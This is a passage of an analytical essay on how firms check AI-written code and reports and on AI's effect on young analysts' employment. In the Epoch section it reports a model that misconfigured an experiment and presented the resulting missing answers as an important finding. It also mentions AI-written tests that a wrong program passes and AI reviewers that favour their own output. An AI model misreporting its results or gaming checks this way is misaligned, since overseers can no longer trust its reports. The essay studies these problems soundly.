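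A limit on the size of each change would probably help with 2,000-line changes that nobody can hold in their head, but it would do much less to reduce the total amount of code to review. Splitting a 600-line change into six leaves the same 600 lines to read, and the reviewer also has to work out how the six parts fit together. At the company with the doubling target, the median change was still only 61 lines long in April 2026, and the reviewers' main trouble was the number of changes.

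### Review by risk

Meta has gone furthest in deciding which code changes need human review. Adams and colleagues describe a system called RADAR, which first checks who or what wrote a proposed change and excludes certain sensitive code. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in Meta's live services. A language model reviews the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that it contains only safe kinds of alteration, such as deleting unused code. If the change also passes automatic checks, RADAR can merge it without human review, while riskier changes go to a person.

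The risk threshold depends on who or what wrote the change. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if it is among the 5% with the lowest estimated risk. For an AI tool that makes one kind of routine change, any change in the lower-risk half can qualify, but only after the tool has gone 60 days without causing an incident. Meta also caps how many changes the tool can merge each day. As in securities trading, people set the limits in advance and software applies them.

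RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers later reverted the changes it merged at a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes. The comparison favors RADAR because it takes the easy cases and leaves the dangerous ones to people. To find out what human review would have added, Meta could send a random sample of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and count the serious problems they find.

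The case for directing reviewers' attention by risk is still strong. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Reviewers who read only the flagged changes would see six times as many dangerous ones as if they read a random tenth. They would not see the other 40% of dangerous changes, so the company would still need tests and a quick way to undo mistakes.

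### Tests

Automatic tests take the least effort of any check, since they run on every change and work the same way each time. A test might place an order in an online shop and confirm that the total is right. If the total is wrong, the change can't go in, no matter who wrote it or how busy the reviewers are.

Tests only cover what somebody thought to test. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed its intended problem but would have broken how almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team realized only after merging it. Other interviewees said that AI-written tests could check nothing meaningful. If an agent misunderstands what the customer wants, it can write the wrong program and then a test that the program passes.

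This is a good reason for people to read the tests even when they don't read all the code. A reviewer who knows that the shop must never charge a customer twice can look for a test of that rule in a minute or two. None of these studies isolates how much tests make up for lost human review, but good tests would make it less surprising that reverts stayed flat at the company in He and colleagues' study.

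### AI reviewers

The most obvious answer to too much AI-written code is to have AI review it, but most of the evidence on this is disappointing or unclear. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source pull requests on which only AI systems had commented with those on which only people had. Projects merged 45% of the AI-only group and 68% of the human-only group. Judging by a count of key terms, many of the AI comments on the abandoned pull requests raised nothing important.

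Good reviewers stop bad changes, so a low merge rate doesn't prove that the reviews were bad. Projects may also leave AI as the only reviewer of contributions that no person cares about. The tools were from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey had newer tools, and 78% of those who used AI for review said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 68% said it had made them faster. But they didn't find it easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't use AI, which may be because the busiest reviewers turned to AI first. More than half of respondents said the AI comments had missed something important at least half the time.

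Catalini and colleagues' objection about shared blind spots applies here too, especially because the same company often supplies both the agent that writes the code and the one that reviews it. A reviewing agent from another supplier might make different mistakes, though this evidence doesn't show how different they would be.

AI review seems to work best before a colleague gets involved. Newman and colleagues found that developers rated a check by the code's author, with AI or by hand, as the most helpful change to the way they worked. The check returns the work of dealing with sloppy code to the person who submitted it, who can fix any bug the AI finds before a colleague reads the code.

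### Human attention to design

If software handles the small errors, reviewers can spend their time on whether a change should be made and whether its design makes sense. In the same survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had already shifted towards such questions. More information for reviewers about the author's intent came second among the measures developers found most helpful.

It helps to review a plan before the agent writes any code. A one-page plan takes a few minutes to read whether the resulting code is 200 lines long or 20,000, so reviewers can keep up with a much larger volume. They can also catch early the mistakes that would be hardest to fix later. But respondents said authors now discuss designs with them in advance less often, because it's so easy to have AI build something and see how it looks.

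A plan also doesn't show what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits for AI laboratories in which the people responsible for a piece of work would explain it to an independent examiner without help from AI. Releases that depend on the work would stop if they couldn't explain it, and resume once they could. The researchers haven't tried this, and a quick-witted engineer might bluff her way through. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether the reviewer finds them. This test is harder to bluff, and it would show when reviewers need a rest or more practice.

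Developers who review only designs will need some of that practice, because an engineer who no longer reads code may not be able to tell whether a plan that sounds sensible will work.

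## Checking AI-written reports and analysis

A programmer can run tests on AI-written code before anyone reads it, but a manager who receives an AI-written market study can automate much less of the checking. Software can confirm that the columns of a table add up, but a person has to judge whether the study answers the client's question and whether it omits anything that would change the answer. If that takes the manager most of a day, using AI to write the study may have saved her little or no time.

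So the time AI saves her depends on how often its work is good enough to use and how long it takes her to check. The main tests of AI on office work give different results for how good it is, largely because they use different measures of success.

### OpenAI's GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The test covers 44 occupations, including compliance officers, news analysts and real estate brokers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied answers to them.

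Other professionals from the same field then rated the AI's answer as better than, as good as or worse than the human one, without knowing which was which, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*. The full test has 30 tasks per occupation, but the published scores come from a smaller set of five per occupation, 220 in all.

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human expert on 47.6% of those tasks. In a later update, the top model reached about 74%, and stronger models have come out since.

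Win rates varied widely by document type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time on PowerPoint presentations and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). GPT-5 won 22% of the time on plain text. Claude was especially good at formatting and slide layout, so the appearance of its documents may have won it some of those comparisons.

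A win in GDPval means that an expert liked the AI's version at least as much as one professional's version. Both could contain mistakes. The model also starts with a complete brief, whereas a junior analyst may have to spend time finding out what the boss wants.

### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI applied a stricter standard by asking whether it would accept the work from an employee. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context that a new hire would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

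In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch graded AI models' work against requirements it would apply to a colleague's work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. A reviewer had to look at the runs to catch the error.

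Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

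Epoch had already dropped one task from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can get before a model is as likely to fail as to succeed. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the models attempt the same ones. Then it fits a curve, which in simplified form is

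*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵏ)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

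A 50% chance of success is not much use to an office that needs reliable work. If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours reaches 80% success only on tasks that take just under seven hours or less.

The models did worse on some tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score work too.

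The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For a 27-hour horizon, that would mean the true value could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

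Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so early growth in the time horizon was easier than it looked. This matters less for recent growth, all of which took place above half an hour.

The biggest doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because it estimates METR horizons from a separate index of model ability. But OpenAI's own report also suggests that the inferred horizons are too long. It estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of staff-assigned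 research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

| | What the model attempts | Who grades it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional task with a complete brief | Experts in the occupation, comparing blind | At least as good as one professional's version |
| Epoch AI | A task from Epoch's own work, with a new hire's context | Epoch, by hand | Meets every requirement for an employee's work |
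| METR's main measure | Mostly software tasks that skilled people have timed | Mostly automatic checks | A correct answer |

The 74%, 82% and 50% figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Epoch's 82% is a share of requirements, and Epoch could not have used the work from any of the tasks without changes.

### When checking pays

Suppose that a task takes a person *h* minutes and that checking the AI's version takes *r*. Let *w* be the probability that the AI's version is usable. The reviewer always spends *r*. If the work turns out to be unusable, she also does the task herself, so on average she spends

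*r + (1 − w)h*

This is less than *h* only if

*r < wh*

In GDPval, experts took an average of about 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's answer. If we round these to 400 and 110, reviewing the AI's version first saves time on average only if it is usable more than 27.5% of the time.

| Share of AI work that is usable | Average human time | Compared with doing it by hand |
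|---|---|---|
| 20% | 430 minutes | 30 minutes slower |
| 27.5% | 400 minutes | no difference |
| 47.6% | 320 minutes | 1.25 times as fast |
| 74% | 214 minutes | 1.9 times as fast |
| 80% | 190 minutes | 2.1 times as fast |
| 95% | 130 minutes | 3.1 times as fast |
| 100% | 110 minutes | 3.6 times as fast |

Axios reported that models completed the GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. But if a person checks every output, and a win or tie counts as usable, the best model of September 2025 saved only a fifth of the human time. Even a perfect model would make the work at most 3.6 times as fast, because the check still takes 110 minutes.

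On plain text, the 2025 models would have wasted time. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of those comparisons, which puts the average at 454 minutes, nearly an hour more than doing the work by hand. This estimate assumes that plain-text tasks take as long as the others to do and check, which may not be true.

The formula assumes that a reviewer must redo a bad version from scratch, which is seldom necessary. If she can repair it in *f* minutes, the average falls to *r + (1 − w)f*. This could make Epoch's results look much better. Even if no output is usable as it stands, a 110-minute check and a 150-minute repair add up to 260 minutes, well under 400.

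She could also send a bad version back to the AI and ask for another. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, she needs *r ÷ w* minutes on average, which is about 138 when *w* is 80%. The break-even point is still 27.5%, and the best possible result is still 110 minutes. In practice, a model that got the task wrong the first time may well get it wrong again.

In another respect, the formula favors the AI, because it assumes that the reviewer is always right and that 110 minutes is enough to find a mistake like the one in GPT-6 Astra's experiment. If a proper check meant going through the raw data and took 250 minutes, the AI's version would have to be usable more than 62.5% of the time to save time, and even perfect work would be only 1.6 times as fast.

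The difficulty remains for longer tasks. At METR's 27-hour horizon, *w* is 50% by definition, so checking saves time on average only if it takes less than 13.5 hours. If checking takes the same share of the working time as in GDPval, it takes 7.4 hours, or about a full working day, to check something that is as likely as not to be wrong. A machine can check the answers to many of METR's tasks in moments, but most reports can't be checked this way.

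The Remote Labor Index applies a stricter test to freelance work. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's version of a real project, such as architecture, animation or data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test first came out. At that rate, trying the AI's version of a 20-hour project saves a client time on average only if she can check it in about three hours or less.

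### Why better models make the check harder to defend

As models improve, checking becomes a larger share of the remaining human work. At *w* = 80%, it takes 110 of the 190 minutes. At 100%, checking is the only human work left, so the firm can save more time only by checking less.

The volume of work adds to the pressure on reviewers. An AI that is a hundred times as fast as a person finishes a 400-minute task in four minutes, and so completes 90 in a six-hour day. Checking all 90 would take more than 27 people working the same hours, and reviewers have other work to do.

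A manager could reasonably ask what the check is worth. Suppose a bad report that reaches the client costs the firm *L*, converted into minutes of staff time. If the firm doesn't check, it loses *(1 − w)L* per report on average. If it does, it spends *r + (1 − w)h*. Skipping the check is cheaper when

*L < h + r ÷ (1 − w)*

At *w* = 80%, the right-hand side is 950 minutes, so the firm should check if a bad report would cost it more than about 16 hours of work. The threshold rises to 43 hours at 95% and 190 hours at 99%, which is more than a month of one person's time, because at 99% the firm has to check about a hundred reports to find one bad one.

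Dropping the check at 99% is sensible for an internal memo that few people will act on, but probably not for a report that supports a merger. So although firms check less as models improve, they haven't necessarily become careless.

Still, this calculation goes wrong in predictable ways. If the firm bears only a quarter of the harm and its client bears the rest, the firm will skip the check at 99% accuracy unless the total harm exceeds 760 hours of work. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad reports, which is plausible when they turn up once in a hundred, the harm needed to justify a check rises from 190 hours to about 373. Hurried reviews catch fewer bad reports, which gives the firm a reason to stop reviewing altogether.

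The firm also has to know *w*, which it learns by checking. Once it stops checking, it may not notice that a new version of the model does worse on the firm's work, or that clients have started sending harder tasks.

### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

In Catalini and colleagues' model of the whole economy, automating a task keeps getting cheaper, while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time and also depends on how long people must wait to see whether a decision worked. The researchers argue that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can check them in seconds.

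The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Sorting invoices would belong in the safe industrial zone, because it's easy to check whether the totals match. A ten-year forecast of copper demand might belong in the runaway risk zone, because an AI can write one in minutes but nobody will know for years whether it was any good. The model predicts that more work will move into the runaway risk zone as automation gets cheaper.

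They expect the supply of reviewers to shrink in two ways. In the first, which they call the Missing Junior Loop, automating entry-level work removes future checkers. In the second, the Codifier's Curse, senior staff help to train their own replacement by writing down what they know so that the firm can train its AI on it.

Besides assuming that expertise builds up through routine work, Catalini and colleagues assume that people have a fixed amount of time and that computing lowers the cost of doing a task much faster than anything lowers the cost of checking it. These assumptions are plausible, but the five main results they list are derived from the model, not from measurements of changes in either cost at real firms. The model can describe how the gap between the two costs might widen, but it can't be used to estimate how wide the gap is now or in which year it becomes dangerous.

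The assumption about checking is the most open to doubt. Checking will always take some human time, but few offices are close to the minimum. A report is quicker to check if it links each figure to the page it came from, and an AI can add those links. GDPval's 109 minutes is an average from one round of testing. To support the model, someone would have to repeat the measurement over several years and find that review time stayed roughly flat while AI systems improved.

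The Missing Junior Loop also depends on firms cutting junior jobs, which payroll data can help to settle, and on people having no other good way to learn. Catalini and colleagues weaken the second assumption themselves, because they expect practice in AI-run simulations to help people master a job faster.

A firm could also reserve some routine work for trainees. With *w* at 95%, the AI and a reviewer need 130 minutes per task. If trainees do one task in ten from scratch, at 400 minutes each, the average rises to 157 minutes, ignoring the time a senior colleague spends on their drafts. That is still far below 400, so reserving this work looks practical. But a rival that keeps no trainees saves an average of 27 minutes per task by comparison and can hire the trained people later.

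### Can AI check the reports?

If human time is the limit, a second AI could do the checking, though Catalini and colleagues warn about shared blind spots. A small example gives an idea of how much these could matter.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports, of which 200 are bad, and an AI checker catches 70% of the bad ones. That leaves 60. If a second checker also catches 70%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only 18 get through. If it misses exactly the same reports as the first, all 60 get through. In both cases, the firm sees a pile of reports that two checkers have approved.

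Recent tests give their warning some support. In its November test, Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, a serious flaw in a reviewer. METR's finding on philosophical arguments is also relevant, since scoring an argument is similar to reviewing an analyst's report.

In the Remote Labor Index, a second AI agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Most of the projects still fell short of professional quality, so an AI critic doesn't guarantee good work. But without a comparison with the same agents working alone, we can't tell how much the critic helped.

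AI checkers are still worth using. Even with identical blind spots, the first checker in the example removed 140 bad reports that would otherwise have taken up a person's time. But its approval is not proof that a report is sound, so a firm can have people thoroughly check a random sample of the reports it cleared. If seven reports in a sample of 100 are bad, the firm knows roughly how far to trust the rest. Checking that sample takes about 183 hours.

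Splitting the checks between software and people also helps. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, or that a growth rate follows from the figures in a table. Neither check requires judging whether the report is good, and people can then skip both. If this cuts the human check from 110 minutes to 60, the maximum speedup rises from 3.6 times as fast to 6.7 times.

### Which decisions need a person?

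Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT Sloan, thinks companies already check too much. In an extract from his book, published by MIT Sloan as *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, he predicts that the firms most likely to fall behind will be those that insist on a person in the loop "for decisions that a machine could have made yesterday". He blames layers of management inherited from the last century. He wants to remove people only from decisions that might not need them.

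The sums above support part of this. If a shop's software reorders milk and gets the quantity slightly wrong, the shop finds out within days and loses very little. Having a manager approve each order costs more than the errors do and delays the delivery. Companies surely have many approvals like this left over from when a clerk made the first decision.

Cheek would hand over the decisions that a machine makes better and faster, but a firm has to know which decisions these are. It can easily see whether the machine is faster, but whether the machine is better is hard to establish when the output is a written analysis. Relins and Birks (2026) examine this problem in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing.

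Relins and Birks compare two kinds of software that police use. A narrow tool, such as one that decides whether two photographs show the same face, is either right or wrong, so its developers can count its errors before any officer relies on it. A general-purpose model that summarises a witness interview can't be scored this way, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out the one remark that helps the suspect. Even where automatic tests exist, they aren't enough. Relins and Birks cite research in which AI-written code that passed its tests was frequently still unfit for use.

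To find a missing remark, an officer has to go back to the interview. Suppose reading the transcript takes an hour and writing a summary takes another 20 minutes, so *h* is 80. Checking the AI's summary takes the same hour of reading and perhaps five minutes of comparison, so *r* is 65. The AI saves time on average only if more than 81% of its summaries are usable, and even a perfect summary saves only 15 minutes. If the officer only glances at the summary, the AI saves nearly all of the 80 minutes, but the officer won't find missing remarks.

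This argument is strong when reading takes most of the time, as in much of an analyst's work. It's weaker when the work is slow to produce but quick to check, such as a complicated spreadsheet whose result has to match a known total.

Relins and Birks want the police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. That seems right for summaries that could affect whether somebody goes to prison. But AI summaries should also be compared with the ones officers write now. Officers leave things out too, and a busy prosecutor may not go back to the recording. A trial could have officers and an AI summarize the same interviews, then count the important omissions in each set. If the AI left out much less, an unchecked AI summary might be better than an unchecked human one.

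Outside policing, a manager can often check only what her decision depends on instead. A 60-page study may contain hundreds of figures, of which three determine whether the company builds a factory. If she can trace those three to their sources in 20 minutes, the AI's work is worth using when they are right more than 5% of the time. She should write down which figures she needs before she opens the report, rather than let the AI choose them, because Epoch's models did badly at picking out key findings.

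## Employment in analytical jobs

Once AI can draft a report in minutes, analysts spend less time drafting. A firm will then need fewer analysts, unless it wants many more reports or checking the drafts takes up the time saved. In 2013, two widely quoted studies tried to quantify this kind of change.

### Two forecasts from 2013

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, which they defined as a probability above 70%. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features in O*NET, the US government's database of job descriptions. Three features concern dexterity and awkward workspaces, two creativity, and four social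 skills such as negotiation. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated.

Frey and Osborne called a job "at risk" if computers could do it within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They didn't estimate how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, regulation and what customers want. Underwriters scored high on this risk largely because the job needs little dexterity, originality or persuasion. None of the nine features measured how hard it is to weigh evidence, or to tell whether somebody else has weighed it well.

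Economists also objected to treating an occupation as a single unit. People with the same job title can do different work, and many jobs classed as automatable include tasks that can't be automated. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used survey data on individual workers' tasks, which lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk of automation to 9%.

The table sets Frey and Osborne's probabilities beside rounded employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

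| Occupation | Probability of being automatable | US jobs in 2012 | US jobs in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 99% | 105,000 | 125,000 |
| Insurance claims staff | 98% | 310,000 | 350,000 |
| Market researchers and marketing specialists | 61% | 415,000 | 940,000 |
| Financial analysts | 23% | 255,000 | 430,000 |
| Management consultants and similar analysts | 13% | 720,000 | 1,075,000 |

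All five occupations grew. The model's ranking was more accurate than the 47% figure would suggest, because the two insurance occupations grew much more slowly than the other three, at about the same pace as total US employment. Frey and Osborne's time frame of "a decade or two" also extends to 2033.

Some of the growth may come from how the Bureau defines occupations. It changed its category for financial analysts during the period, and it counts market researchers together with marketing specialists, who do rather different work. It does not count junior consultants or junior investment bankers separately. The counts are a fair early test of the 2013 estimates, but most of AI's progress on office work came after 2024, so they are a poor guide to employment in 2026.

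The McKinsey Global Institute's *Disruptive technologies* projected that by 2025 the automation of knowledge work could add productivity equal to the output of 110 to 140 million full-time workers, worth $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year. McKinsey counted about 230 million knowledge workers worldwide, so the extra output would have equalled roughly half or more of what they produced. McKinsey described this as a potential gain, and it could have come as more output instead of fewer jobs.

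The projection was at least several years too early. Nothing of that size had appeared in productivity figures by 2025. Even in late 2026, only 25% of American workplaces used AI, including those that used it for one small task, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Young workers in the most exposed jobs

Total employment can hide a change that affects only newcomers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such a change in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

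The main exposure measure averages scores for the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this directly, 0.5 if somebody would first have to build extra software around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four tasks that score 1, four that score 0.5 and two that score 0 has an exposure of (4 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

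A task counts as exposed even if AI only helps the worker do it faster, which may make her worth more to her employer, so 60% exposure doesn't mean AI can replace 60% of the worker. Exposure has much the same weakness as "at risk" had in 2013, because it describes what the technology might do to a job but not whether anyone will lose one.

Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is a 19% shortfall in young workers in the exposed occupations, which now employ 89 for every 100 in 2022 but would employ 110 if they had grown as fast as the rest (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

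Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of jobs. The gap for young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them into exposed jobs. Firms don't seem to have got rid of their young staff faster, since departures fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests that hand over a task from those where the user works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell where people mostly handed tasks over. Each standard deviation more of this kind of use was associated with employment about 10 percentage points lower among those aged 22 to 25, nearly 4 points lower at ages 26 to 30, and hardly lower at all among people over 40. Where people mostly worked with the model, there was no such fall, and employment was slightly higher for the over-40s.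 These results are what one would expect if young analysts do the work that is easiest to hand over.

### Was it AI?

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. These conditions, rather than AI, may explain why young people had trouble finding work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusting for other differences between them.

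| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The test is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier rate rises and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

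Over-hiring in technology doesn't explain much of the decline either. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the result, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. But the pandemic boom reached other office work too. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, which leaves about 17 that the end of the boom doesn't explain.

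Education is the most serious alternative explanation for the gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap from about 18 points to about 9, and with all three adjustments, what remains could be due to chance. The market for young graduates may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right, and the study treats the two estimates as a range.

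The timing is another reason to doubt that AI started the decline. In yearly averages, the gap had already reached about 13 points by 2024, nearly two-thirds of its size in mid-2026. The models of 2023 and 2024 were much worse at office work than those that Epoch AI still turned down in November 2026. Firms may have held back on hiring in anticipation of better models, or fairly weak models may have been enough for the simplest junior tasks. Alternatively, something else may have started the decline and AI may have added to it later.

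The payroll sample covers only part of the economy. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance. Within professional, information and financial services, however, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The finding therefore seems better supported for the industries where most analysts work than for the country as a whole, although those industries also employ receptionists and bookkeepers.

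Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they don't estimate AI's effect. AI is a plausible cause of a good part of the gap in young people's hiring, but the 19% figure doesn't measure that effect.

### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, examined the permanent contracts that French employers gave to people aged 21 to 29. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers combined administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' AI use. They also used a language model to rate how far AI could do each occupation's tasks, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact those tasks require.

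Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. Departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

The falls in hiring and departures largely cancel out in the headcount. If firms used to hire 1,000 young people a year into exposed jobs and lose 1,000, they would now hire 720 and lose 770. The number employed would shrink by only 50 a year, but there would be 280 fewer openings for people seeking these jobs. This fits the study's finding that total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

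Statistics Canada was more doubtful, concluding that AI is not necessarily why young Canadians are finding it harder to get work, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Total employment in Canada grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in jobs at every level of exposure to AI, though generally more slowly for younger workers. These totals could still hide an effect on the young, as they do in the American payroll data. A weak labour market and AI could also both be reducing youth hiring, as they may be in France, where it fell even in the least exposed jobs but much further in the most exposed. The relative effects of the two may well differ between countries.

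### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the monthly average attributed to AI is roughly 0.3% of the total.

Lichtenberg explains that the count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It misses hiring freezes, vacancies that companies don't advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, which the payroll studies suggest are the main ways exposed jobs have changed. Goldman's own model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026.

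Counts of job cuts attributed to AI can overstate how many workers it has replaced. The French Treasury notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI, which is different from replacing them with software. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies announced job cuts, said that the money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing them.

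The monthly numbers vary too much to show a trend. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 announced job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month, and 1,265 that October. The technology didn't get worse between those months, but a few large announcements, or a change in which explanation investors like to hear, can change the figure a lot.

### What employers say about analysts

Employers in analytical fields have been fairly open about hiring less. PwC, which employs many junior accountants and consultants, had planned to hire 100,000 people by 2026. Gizmodo reported that its global chairman said the firm had dropped the plan because it now had AI. In 2024 The New York Times reported that executives at several large banks, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, were discussing how far to cut their hiring of junior analysts and were considering cuts of up to two-thirds.

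These are plans and explanations, not job counts. A chairman who has to cancel a hiring target would presumably rather blame new technology than weak demand for consulting. The banks were discussing cuts, and no official series records how many first-year analysts they then hired.

Layoffs at an insurer don't necessarily involve analysts. Allwork.Space (2026) lists the German insurer Allianz among companies with layoffs linked to AI, but press reports at the time said the jobs were mainly in the call centres of its travel insurance business.

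There is less measured evidence on analysts themselves. The French study's most exposed group includes managers who carry out economic, financial or commercial studies, a category close to analysts. But the 28% fall is for the whole group, which also includes translators, journalists and word-processing operators. In the United States, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Goldman memo in October 2026 described the effects of AI as increasingly visible in finance and administrative services as well as technology. Industry-level figures, however, don't separate analytical staff such as underwriters from the support staff who work with them.

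A good test would need the age, occupation and start date of every underwriter, claims examiner and financial analyst in the country, month by month. The main monthly survey of American households is too small because it reaches few people of a given age in any one occupation. ADP has this detail only for its clients' employees, and it can't track workers who moved to firms outside the sample.

### Cheaper analysis and the demand for it

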